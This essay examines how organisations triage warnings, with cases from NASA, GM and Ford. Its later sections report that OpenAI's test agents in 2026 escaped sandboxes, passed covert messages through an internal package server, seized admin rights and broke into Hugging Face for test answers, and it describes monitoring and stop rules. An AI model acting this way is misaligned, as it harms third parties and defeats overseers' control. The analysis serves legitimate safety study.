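NASA's headquarters safety office also produced a reassuring estimate, a 99% chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. The analysts had counted only the flights since the last known loss, which left out three earlier losses. They had also treated the left and right ramps alike, although only the left had ever shed foam. One loss in 61 flights with two ramps each gives a rate of 0.8%, which presumably produced the 99% estimate. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined the 72 flights with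 usable pictures of the left ramp and found seven losses, or about 10%. NASA knew of only four losses at the time, but even those give a rate of nearly 6%. Over ten flights, a 1% rate means about a one-in-ten chance of another loss, while a 10% rate means a chance of nearly two in three.

Losing foam is much less serious than losing a shuttle, and the managers noted in their briefing slides that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. That record is real evidence, but it can rule out only a risk above about 2.6% per flight, and few people would board an airliner with that risk.

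The record was also worse than it looked. In December 1988, debris from a booster gouged Atlantis in 707 places and knocked off a whole tile. The missing tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later said the heat might otherwise have burned through. Mission Control had asked that crew to inspect the shuttle with a camera on its robotic arm the day after launch. Fourteen years later, managers declined to have Columbia's crew look for damage or to request pictures from orbit.

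Vaughan wrote most of the Columbia report's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the chapter's agreement with her theory is not independent support. The documents are better evidence because anyone can read how the reasons for closing the records changed from one flight to the next.

### Judging a lucky escape

Investigators who know the outcome will find warnings in any file. Experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same facts and changing only the outcome. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure, depending on the version. People rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure.

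In one experiment from their second set of studies, everyone saw the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability that something would go wrong, so it is harder to argue that they had sensibly learned from experience.

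The experiments involved hypothetical decisions, so participants faced no real consequences for a wrong guess. But the results suggest that a triager may rank an event that caused no harm too low, even without pressure from a manager.

Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the abstract of a follow-up by the same two researchers and Matthew Cronin. It reports that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while people who see them as disasters that almost happened become more careful. Both descriptions are true of the same event. This suggests that the description a triager reads can affect the decision, though the study didn't test whether neutral names bring in more reports.

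Dillon and Tinsley also regard the failure to hold managers accountable for near misses as a lost chance to learn. Holding them accountable is hard to reconcile with non-punitive reporting, because in the earlier incentive model it raises *F* for an event that did no harm and is easy to hide. A company can keep most of the benefit by judging managers on what they do after they learn of a near miss. The man who configured the sandbox then has little to fear from the record, but his manager has to explain why nobody acted on it for a month.

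### General Motors' list of words

In May 2014 General Motors signed a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, and agreed to pay $35 million for reporting a deadly ignition-switch defect too late. The order reproduced part of a 2008 company presentation on how to write about safety problems. Employees were told to avoid lurid expressions such as "deathtrap", "rolling sarcophagus" and "Challenger", but also the words "defect", "safety", "serious" and "problem". The suggested replacement for "defect" was "does not perform to design".

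GM defended its list by saying it wanted employees to stick to facts, which is a respectable aim and close to IEEE's. The word "deathtrap" conveys an engineer's alarm without describing what is wrong with the switch. But American law requires a carmaker to notify the regulator within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. Removing "safety" and "defect" from the records makes it easier for a company never to reach that decision, and leaves less evidence for lawyers who may later request its documents. GM's list discouraged even people who already knew they were looking at a defect from saying so.

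The original mistake was several years older than the list, so the list cannot have caused it. According to lawyer Anton Valukas's 2014 report to GM's board, engineers recorded in 2004 that a driver could accidentally knock the key out of position and stall the car. They classified the stall as a "customer convenience" issue because they did not realise that turning the switch also disabled the airbags. In 2005 they closed the record without a repair, partly because none of the solutions had an "acceptable business case". GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

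Of these cases, this is perhaps the closest to ordinary software triage. An employee noticed the problem, opened a record and considered the cost of a repair, but a wrong severity rating made the rest of the process almost irrelevant. The process could fail this way in 2005 without anyone concealing anything. The company should at least have reconsidered the rating as more reports came in of crashes in which the airbags had not opened.

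### What the Pinto memo was for

Critics of cost estimates usually cite the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published figures from a Ford memo and accused the company of having calculated that letting people burn was cheaper than a repair at $11 a car. The figures are real:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
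|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, corrected much of the story. Ford's analysts wrote the memo in 1973, after the Pinto was already on sale, to argue against a rule the regulator had proposed. They were estimating fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, in cars and light trucks of every make sold in the United States. The regulator had supplied the $200,000 value for a life. So the memo does not show that Ford weighed the lives of Pinto drivers against $11 when it designed the car.

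The memo is weak evidence that putting a price on harm makes companies callous. That does not clear Ford, whose own crash tests had shown the tank leaking and whose engineers knew of cheap ways to protect it.

Ford's calculation does show how much can depend on one contestable input, which readers who see only the totals would miss. If the other figures stay the same, the modification's benefits match its cost when a life is valued at about $690,000, roughly three and a half times the value Ford used. The US Department of Transportation now uses more than $13 million, well above that threshold even after adjusting for inflation.

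Dennis Gioia's recollections are more worrying for triage than the memo. Gioia coordinated recalls at Ford from 1973 to 1975 and later became a professor of management. In a 1992 essay, he described sorting through many reports for problems that were frequent or had an obvious faulty part. A few reports of Pintos catching fire after low-speed collisions did not stand out, and he and his colleagues voted against a recall. He drove a Pinto and sold it to his sister. Before joining Ford he had thought of himself as a critic of business ethics, but he could not remember seeing the case as an ethical question while he worked there.

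People can also change estimates to suit the business. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk staff found that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

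### Were the names to blame?

Defenders of triage can reply that the fault in these cases lay in how people acted on a record, not in how it was worded. The O-ring case supports them, since the shuttle flew despite the blunt label "Criticality 1". Too much analysis wasn't NASA's problem either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for it. The shuttle programme's manager listed five communication or organisational failures behind the Challenger launch, and the Rogers Commission traced four of them to faults in the safety programme, including in how it reported problems.

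Shore and Warden (2021), in *No Bugs*, a chapter of a guide to software development, regard arguing over names as a waste of time. They say companies distinguish bugs, defects, errors, issues and anomalies to assign blame "correctly", when all that matters is whether the team will do something about the problem. If it will, the work goes into the plan. They also warn that rewarding or punishing teams for defect counts leads people to hide bugs.

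This is good advice for a small team that can fix most things the same day. It fails where the name determines who has to act, as it did at NASA and arguably at GM, because people there were really arguing over whether to do anything. Shore and Warden also advise teams to either discard bugs that are not worth fixing or record a decision not to fix them. For AI agents, only recording the decision is safe. If the engineer's colleagues had discarded the four earlier connections as trivial, nobody could tell whether a fifth was unusual.

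Another reply is that a count with an escalation limit, as in the triage procedure described earlier, resists drift because nobody's sense of what is normal enters into it. The shuttle's record allows a rough check. Up to the end of 1983, NASA recovered the boosters from eight flights, and the Rogers Commission lists damage or signs of heat at the O-rings on two of them. At that rate, about four of the next 15 flights should have had damage, and a limit three standard deviations higher would be just under ten. The actual number was 11, even without counting mere signs of heat. A manager who had never heard of an O-ring could have seen that something had changed. (The Commission suspected a new leak test at higher pressure, which may have blown holes in the putty that protected the rings.)

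The tenth damaged flight, however, took off only nine weeks before Challenger. With so few flights, a limit on severity would have taken effect much sooner than a limit on the count. NASA did set a limit based on severity in July 1985, after finding that gas had got past a main O-ring and damaged the backup. It placed a formal constraint on later launches, so none could go ahead until somebody lifted it. The problem report shows that the booster project manager at Marshall waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and it includes a handwritten note that the "constraint can be lifted by project manager".

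A limit therefore protects against drift only if people who are behind schedule for a launch cannot lift it themselves. Kroll and colleagues similarly distinguish letting someone raise a concern from agreeing beforehand that it will be decisive. Without that agreement, people argue the case again each time, and five harmless flights strengthen the argument for a sixth.

### Neutral when filing, blunt when deciding

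Recording and counting anomalies are the parts of triage most likely to reduce denial. They would have given the 1981 O-ring damage a numbered record, and they let someone see a trend that each manager had explained away one flight at a time. The risk of complacency comes later, when somebody rates the severity, estimates the cost or closes the record, because each of these steps can lead people to treat an open question as settled.

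This suggests using neutral language only at filing. The engineer's neutral title is right then because she doesn't yet know what happened. Once her colleague establishes that the agent could have deleted everything on the server, the first line of the record should say so, and should add that only the agent's own behaviour prevented it. If the company decides to leave the gap open for a month, the closing note should name the rule the company is breaking, and the permission should expire at the end of the month.

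Somebody also has to argue against closing. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or the others saw it as a formality. The owners of the results server would be better at this than an appointee, since the next agent might delete their work.

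## What did AI developers do when staff or monitors noticed something wrong?

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents behaved much like the agent in the engineer's log, but on a far larger scale. They escaped the closed environments where OpenAI trained and tested them, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face. People at OpenAI had seen part of this about six weeks earlier. Most of what outsiders know about who noticed what comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The report is frank in places, but it identifies people only by role, and OpenAI was describing its own mistakes.

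The agents were working on training tasks and on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It did not intend the agents to roam the internet or contact agents working on other tasks. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, and in May they began using it to leave one another messages.

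### What people saw before the break-in

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI has not disclosed which team noticed, what the team called the problem or whom it told. It has disclosed that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or what it meant. The team may have told nobody, or told a manager who thought it unimportant. Those would be different failures, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which one happened.

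On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing machines on its research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

That decision looks terrible in hindsight, but the responders may have had a fairly innocent reason for it. ExploitGym tests whether agents can break into things, so someone on call who saw agents probing a network and learned that they belonged to a hacking test could think the alert was explained. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the responders' reasoning. If it is right, they took a known cause as a sign that the activity was harmless, even though OpenAI had not permitted it. They also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator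 rights over Artifactory the day before.

Suppose that stopping the run to investigate would have taken two days. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reported that OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its new models. By a rough break-even calculation that counts only lost time and ignores the harm to Hugging Face, stopping in June only needed a better than one-in-seven chance of preventing the longer pause to be worthwhile. The on-call staff could not have known about the two weeks, but they could have asked how bad the consequences of continuing would have to be to justify a two-day stop.

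Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. The next day an alert brought in incident responders, who this time found that somebody or something had administrator-level control of the service. They opened a security incident, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July.

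As a response to a compromised server, this was quick and competent. The responders fixed the defect they had found, and rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. Just after midnight on 8 July, by the clock OpenAI uses in its report, agents got back onto the internet by a different route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. As far as the public evidence shows, nobody saw the May observation, the June alert and the July incident together. Anyone who had might have noticed that these agents looked for another way through whenever something blocked them.

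### Hugging Face found out first

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They were apparently looking for answers to the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face published a post blaming the attack on an autonomous AI agent system. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

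Two days later OpenAI's security tool raised another alert about Artifactory, and staff again traced it to ExploitGym. This time they began stopping the runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, so it seemed likely that both companies were looking at the same event. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the event on 21 July.

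Accounts of the discovery differ slightly. The Decoder, relying on Reuters and one of Hugging Face's founders, dates the companies' first contact to around 20 July, which leaves out the customer enquiry. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. OpenAI's dates are compatible with that.

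| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | How they classified it | How far the news went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | Not disclosed | Not to the leaders who handled the July security incident |
| 27 June | A security tool, then responders | Activity from a test that could continue | On-call staff; OpenAI has disclosed nothing further |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems, then responders | A security incident affecting Artifactory | The leaders of incident response, and JFrog |
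| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An attack by an AI agent system | The FBI and the public |
| 19–20 July | A security tool, then investigators | Unexpected model behaviour, then a link to the Hugging Face attack | Executives, Hugging Face and, on 21 July, the public |

The June alert came 14 days before the break-in began. OpenAI's own staff stopped the agents twice, each time because of an outage or an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials. The agents' messages to each other never led anyone to stop them.

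### Emails to executives

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

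*OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), summarises more of the same article. The two employees said that no extra safeguards followed their emails. They also said that colleagues had raised similar worries for months, and that the company either ignored them or acted too slowly. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all safety reports seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that it recognised the need to move faster and had slowed some of its AI development. He does not dispute the emails in that summary.

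The Times saw the messages, so there is little reason to doubt what the employees wrote or how the executives answered. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' account. The warning was about monitoring in general and did not report agents leaving each other notes. It may have predated the notes.

Still, the employees were right about the weakness. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter companion to the technical report, OpenAI admits that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests in which the agents broke out. These monitors scan the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and they would have had plenty to find. One agent, for example, described the others' activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and decided not to join in.

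Outsiders who reported flaws also had a mixed reception. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared chat channel that it was sad to see them go to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In the incentive model, the initial response is a large *F*, and the later apology and payment are a modest *b*. Other researchers have probably noticed that the criticism came first.

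In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. According to 凤凰网, the report sat in OpenAI's official scheme until Patrick Wardle, one of the foundation's analysts, contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company. They responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Most people who find a flaw don't have contacts at the company, and would presumably have waited longer with the same report.

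### Fear, ranking or the release date

The early signs did not stop the agents, perhaps because staff were afraid to report what they saw, someone ranked the reports too low, or leaders knew about the danger and put the release date first.

Fear of speaking up is the explanation that would most strengthen the case against zero-defects mandates, but it has the least support here. Two employees wrote to top executives, colleagues complained for months, and on-call responders followed up their alerts. Nothing in the evidence points to fear, but the evidence does not rule it out, because frightened people leave less of a record. The emails the Times saw would not include a warning that somebody was too nervous to send, and the team that noticed the message board in May might have kept quiet out of fear.

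Poor ranking is the best-supported explanation. The responders on 27 June knew most of what was happening and decided that the test could continue. The ranking was better on 5 July, when somebody opened a security incident, but the incident was about a server. Server specialists fixed the server, but the information that agents were cooperating without permission didn't reach them. OpenAI seems to accept this explanation. It wrote that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

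The case also resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, though six weeks is a short time for people to start accepting a problem as normal. Both cases clearly involved a habit of fixing the damage and resuming work without establishing the cause.

The release date instead explains why OpenAI was monitoring so little. The executives' answer to the emails is direct evidence that they put speed ahead of extra monitoring. But no public evidence shows that any executive knew about the message board before July and decided to let it run. OpenAI's denial covers only the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, and doesn't address what other senior people knew. OpenAI also hasn't explained why testing resumed two days after responders found a compromised server, so a schedule may have played a part there too.

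These explanations are compatible. If executives decline to pay for monitoring because of a deadline, the person on call has less information and is more likely to rank an alert too low. That can be an honest mistake, even though the executives' decision made it much more likely.

The incentive model needs a small change to cover this. In the sandbox example, the penalty *F* fell on the man who would have to report his own mistake. At OpenAI, the executives who received the warning had something to lose, because acting on it might have delayed a model. Promising not to punish the two employees would have changed nothing, since they had already spoken up. Someone needed the authority to act on their warning without the agreement of people with a stake in the launch.

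No public evidence points to a zero-incidents target. Neither OpenAI nor its critics have mentioned bonuses tied to incident counts or a streak of incident-free days that people wanted to keep. Their silence is limited evidence, because a company would be unlikely to put its bonus terms in a technical report. People did describe pressure to meet a deadline, which can make a report just as unwelcome as a target can. The Hugging Face case therefore better illustrates a serious warning being passed over in triage than concealment under a zero-defects mandate.

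### A rule for stopping

Most of OpenAI's planned changes deal with ranking incidents by severity. It is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing incident response plan, and severity levels will determine when staff must escalate and which teams must take part. The procedure will also specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which someone had to work out on the spot in June and July.

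The most concrete change is OpenAI's time limit for responding to alerts. OpenAI has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity is detected, and the worst alerts page people at any hour. Once paged, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever is running. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

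Under the new rule, someone has to justify continuing, whereas on 27 June someone would have had to justify stopping. Since the June responders had confirmed that the agents were probing the network, the rule would have required them to pause if the alert counted as one of the most severe. For less severe alerts, the outcome still depends on how someone ranks them. Responders could also disagree about what "false positive" means in a hacking test, because one could say that an agent probing a network is only doing what it was assigned to do.

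OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That result is less impressive than it appears, because OpenAI had used lessons from this incident to improve the monitors' detection of such behaviour. A new case in September was a fairer test. OpenAI disclosed that newly introduced safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and a review found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time.

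OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models, and on 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. 凤凰网 does not identify the researchers. This is the clearest public case of concerns stopping an OpenAI release, and it is evidence that the company sometimes acts on them. But the decision followed two months of alarming headlines, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would have handled the same concerns in May.

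The new procedure covers problems noticed by employees as well as by monitors. But OpenAI's outline includes no promise about how the company will treat employees who report problems, or whether they will get an answer. The Department of Defense's error-cause removal scheme gave workers a right to an answer in 1965. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the company's main document on severe risks. Such a promise would fit naturally there.

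### One disclosure after another

OpenAI added to its account over the summer after its first public statement on 21 July. On 5 August two of its staff told the Black Hat security conference that the origins of the breach went back to 7 May, according to Fortune (2026), which relied on another outlet's account of the session. The late-May observation and the on-call advice of 27 June appeared in the technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the first disclosure. It is normal for an investigation to take that long, but the public learned about the agents' actions well before it learned what people had known.

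CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that outside researchers had found agents hijacking Hugging Face accounts and looking for weaknesses in the site as early as May. OpenAI had already described agents using other people's leaked credentials there on 26 May, but it had no evidence linking this to the July attack. For triage, the connection hardly matters, because two incidents involving the same company and the same sort of agent are a pattern whether or not one led to the other.

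By the end of September, OpenAI's systems were known to have broken into other organisations, or tried to, in about a dozen incidents. The targets included US government agency websites. OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected, and employees told the Times to expect more incidents. Most of these cases seem to have been found by searching old records, so they are little evidence of whether staff now report new incidents more quickly.

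Anthropic has said that it searched its transcripts in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and it found the cases of its Claude models getting into third parties' systems. According to 凤凰网, Google and Meta also disclosed similar escapes, in which their systems attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge. The only evidence linking their disclosures to the others is that they came in the same period.

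Such a wave could have several causes. OpenAI's disclosure showed other developers what to search for, which would be enough by itself if they had never looked. It also gave possible victims a reason to check their own logs, so a company that kept quiet ran a higher risk of exposure (a higher *q*). And being the second company to disclose is less embarrassing than being the first. Anthropic's search fits the simplest explanation, that developers hadn't looked before, because a company can't weigh whether to confess until it knows what it has done. A competitor's honest account may help a company learn about its own failures more than another reporting form would.

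### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, and the company defended itself publicly the next day.

The two sides disagree about almost everything except the dismissals themselves. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives each researcher's version:

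- Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.
- Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits that OpenAI had let examine the attack. He said OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.
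- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account she once needed the access for work, and had tried and failed to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that OpenAI did not publicly give more specific reasons. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The same leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included continued work with outside researchers. The letter defended Balesni, saying he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. METR declined to comment.

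Outsiders cannot determine who is right. An employee can both leak confidential material and be an inconvenient critic, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly against some people than others. Wang's case in particular depends on facts that IT department records could presumably settle, if either side released them.

The claimed effect on other staff is easier to think about, because it doesn't depend on who is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the three as writing that communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, and nobody has published figures on how many concerns OpenAI's staff raised before and after October. But the mechanism is familiar from Network Rail, where even mistaken beliefs about punishment discouraged reporting.

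Staff at OpenAI now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over their handling of information, that at least two of them had worked closely with outside investigators, and that the company won't say publicly what they did wrong. A careful engineer could conclude that it is safest to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, including fairness to the three. It could still publish, without discussing their cases, what employees may show an outside evaluator, what they must remove first and who can approve an exception. This would help engineers whether or not the dismissals were fair.

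The dismissals can't explain anything that happened between May and July, because they came later. They also concern what employees share outside the company, rather than what they report to a manager. The engineer with a stray connection in her log therefore has no direct reason to worry about them, though she might if she thinks the employees were really dismissed for being a nuisance.

### What the outside investigators examined

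METR and Redwood Research had access to internal records of the attack, more than most companies have allowed after an embarrassing failure. They described their investigation as brief, and many people in AI safety have since called for outside evaluators to get more access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to expand that access. Balesni fears that the company will use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators.

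The bigger limit was the scope of the outside work, which OpenAI describes as an assessment of how its models behaved. OpenAI left the conduct of the people around them, including who saw the message board in May and why the test continued in June, to its own review, which it had not finished by the time of the report. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked some of the main technical findings, but OpenAI had engaged its outside experts to assist its lawyers. American companies often do this, partly because it can help keep an expert's work confidential.

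Independent reviewers have checked what the agents did, but accounts of the human decisions come from OpenAI and from employees who spoke to reporters. After a crash, by contrast, aviation investigators examine the crew and the controllers as closely as the aircraft.

### What the companies promise their staff

OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, the same year it gave up agreements that had discouraged former employees from criticising it. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

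The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, offered staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the official responsible for the policy. It also committed Anthropic to protecting those who report from retaliation, creating a way to take reports to the board, and not using non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind's staff are covered by Google's code of conduct, which forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible violation of the code, company policy or the law. This rule applies across Google and has little to do with AI.

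On paper, Anthropic made the most specific promises about safety, OpenAI was the most open about its procedure, and Google relied on a general ban. How well a published policy works also depends on how much people believe in it. OpenAI had one throughout 2026, but the two employees who emailed executives still ended up talking to the Times.

All of these rules mainly concern wrongdoing, such as a breach of the law or of a company's commitments. The team that saw an agent leaving notes in May had noticed something odd, but had not caught anybody doing anything wrong. Using a whistleblowing policy to report an oddity in a colleague's experiment is excessive and rather insulting. The team needed something closer to a triage record, because filing one accuses nobody and a named person has to act on it by a deadline. A company can have an excellent whistleblowing policy and still lack such a record,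 and none of the three companies commits to one in the rules described here.

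## Do AI incident laws encourage companies to report or to stay silent?

OpenAI told the public in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but American law probably did not require it to tell anyone. State laws on AI incidents mostly cover events in which someone died or was hurt. They require little detail about those events and do almost nothing to encourage companies to report less serious ones.

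### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as following one template. All three require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

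- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

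The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must tell the European Commission's AI Office about "serious incidents" without undue delay. A single death qualifies, as does serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. So does serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, adds deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm.

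| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duty in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

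California and Illinois cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, which will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

An incident report in California can be very short. It needs the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The public cannot obtain it under California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must also produce an anonymised, aggregated summary of the reports each year.

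The fines differ far more than the deadlines. California counts a developer as large once its yearly revenue passes $500 million, and ZwillGen, a law firm, puts the maximum penalty for such a company at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of its revenue. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in delays and lost customers. If the fine is the only extra penalty for concealment and reporting brings no benefit, as in the earlier incentive model, a $1 million fine makes reporting worthwhile only if the chance of discovery exceeds 91%. The largest EU fine for a company with revenue of $10 billion is $300 million, which lowers that threshold to about 3%. In practice, a cover-up also damages a company's reputation, so the Californian fine is only a small part of the deterrent.

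### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena checked whether the breach met the shared definition. Only California's law was in force by then. Three of the four kinds of incident were easy to rule out, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind, involving a deceptive model, has several conditions that must all be met.

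**Deception to subvert controls.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving their developer. But they may just have used every means they could find, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. In its August technical report, OpenAI added that agents had taken control of Artifactory and left one another messages there. Taking over a server certainly subverts a control, but leaving unauthorised messages on it is not necessarily deceptive.

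The behavior must occur **outside a test designed to elicit it**. The breach happened during a hacking test, so a company could argue that the test was designed to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the condition was still arguably met, because the test called for attacks in a controlled environment and nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest condition to satisfy. Agents that can hack by themselves make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI. Hacking a company for test answers is also far less serious than causing 50 deaths.

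When a law requires a report only if several conditions all hold, an event can be excluded even if each condition is plausible. Suppose a company's lawyer puts the chances that three conditions hold at 60%, 70% and 30%. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 13%, so the lawyer can honestly advise that no report is due.

California's officials agreed that the breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the think tank GovAI. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its list of incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, which fits the breach much better. But SB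 1047 also applied only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster, so OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not qualify.

GovAI records that OpenAI notified EU authorities. One case cannot show that the lower threshold was the reason, since OpenAI had also told the public and so had nothing left to conceal. The EU duty also has gaps. GovAI notes that it requires neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons among developers.

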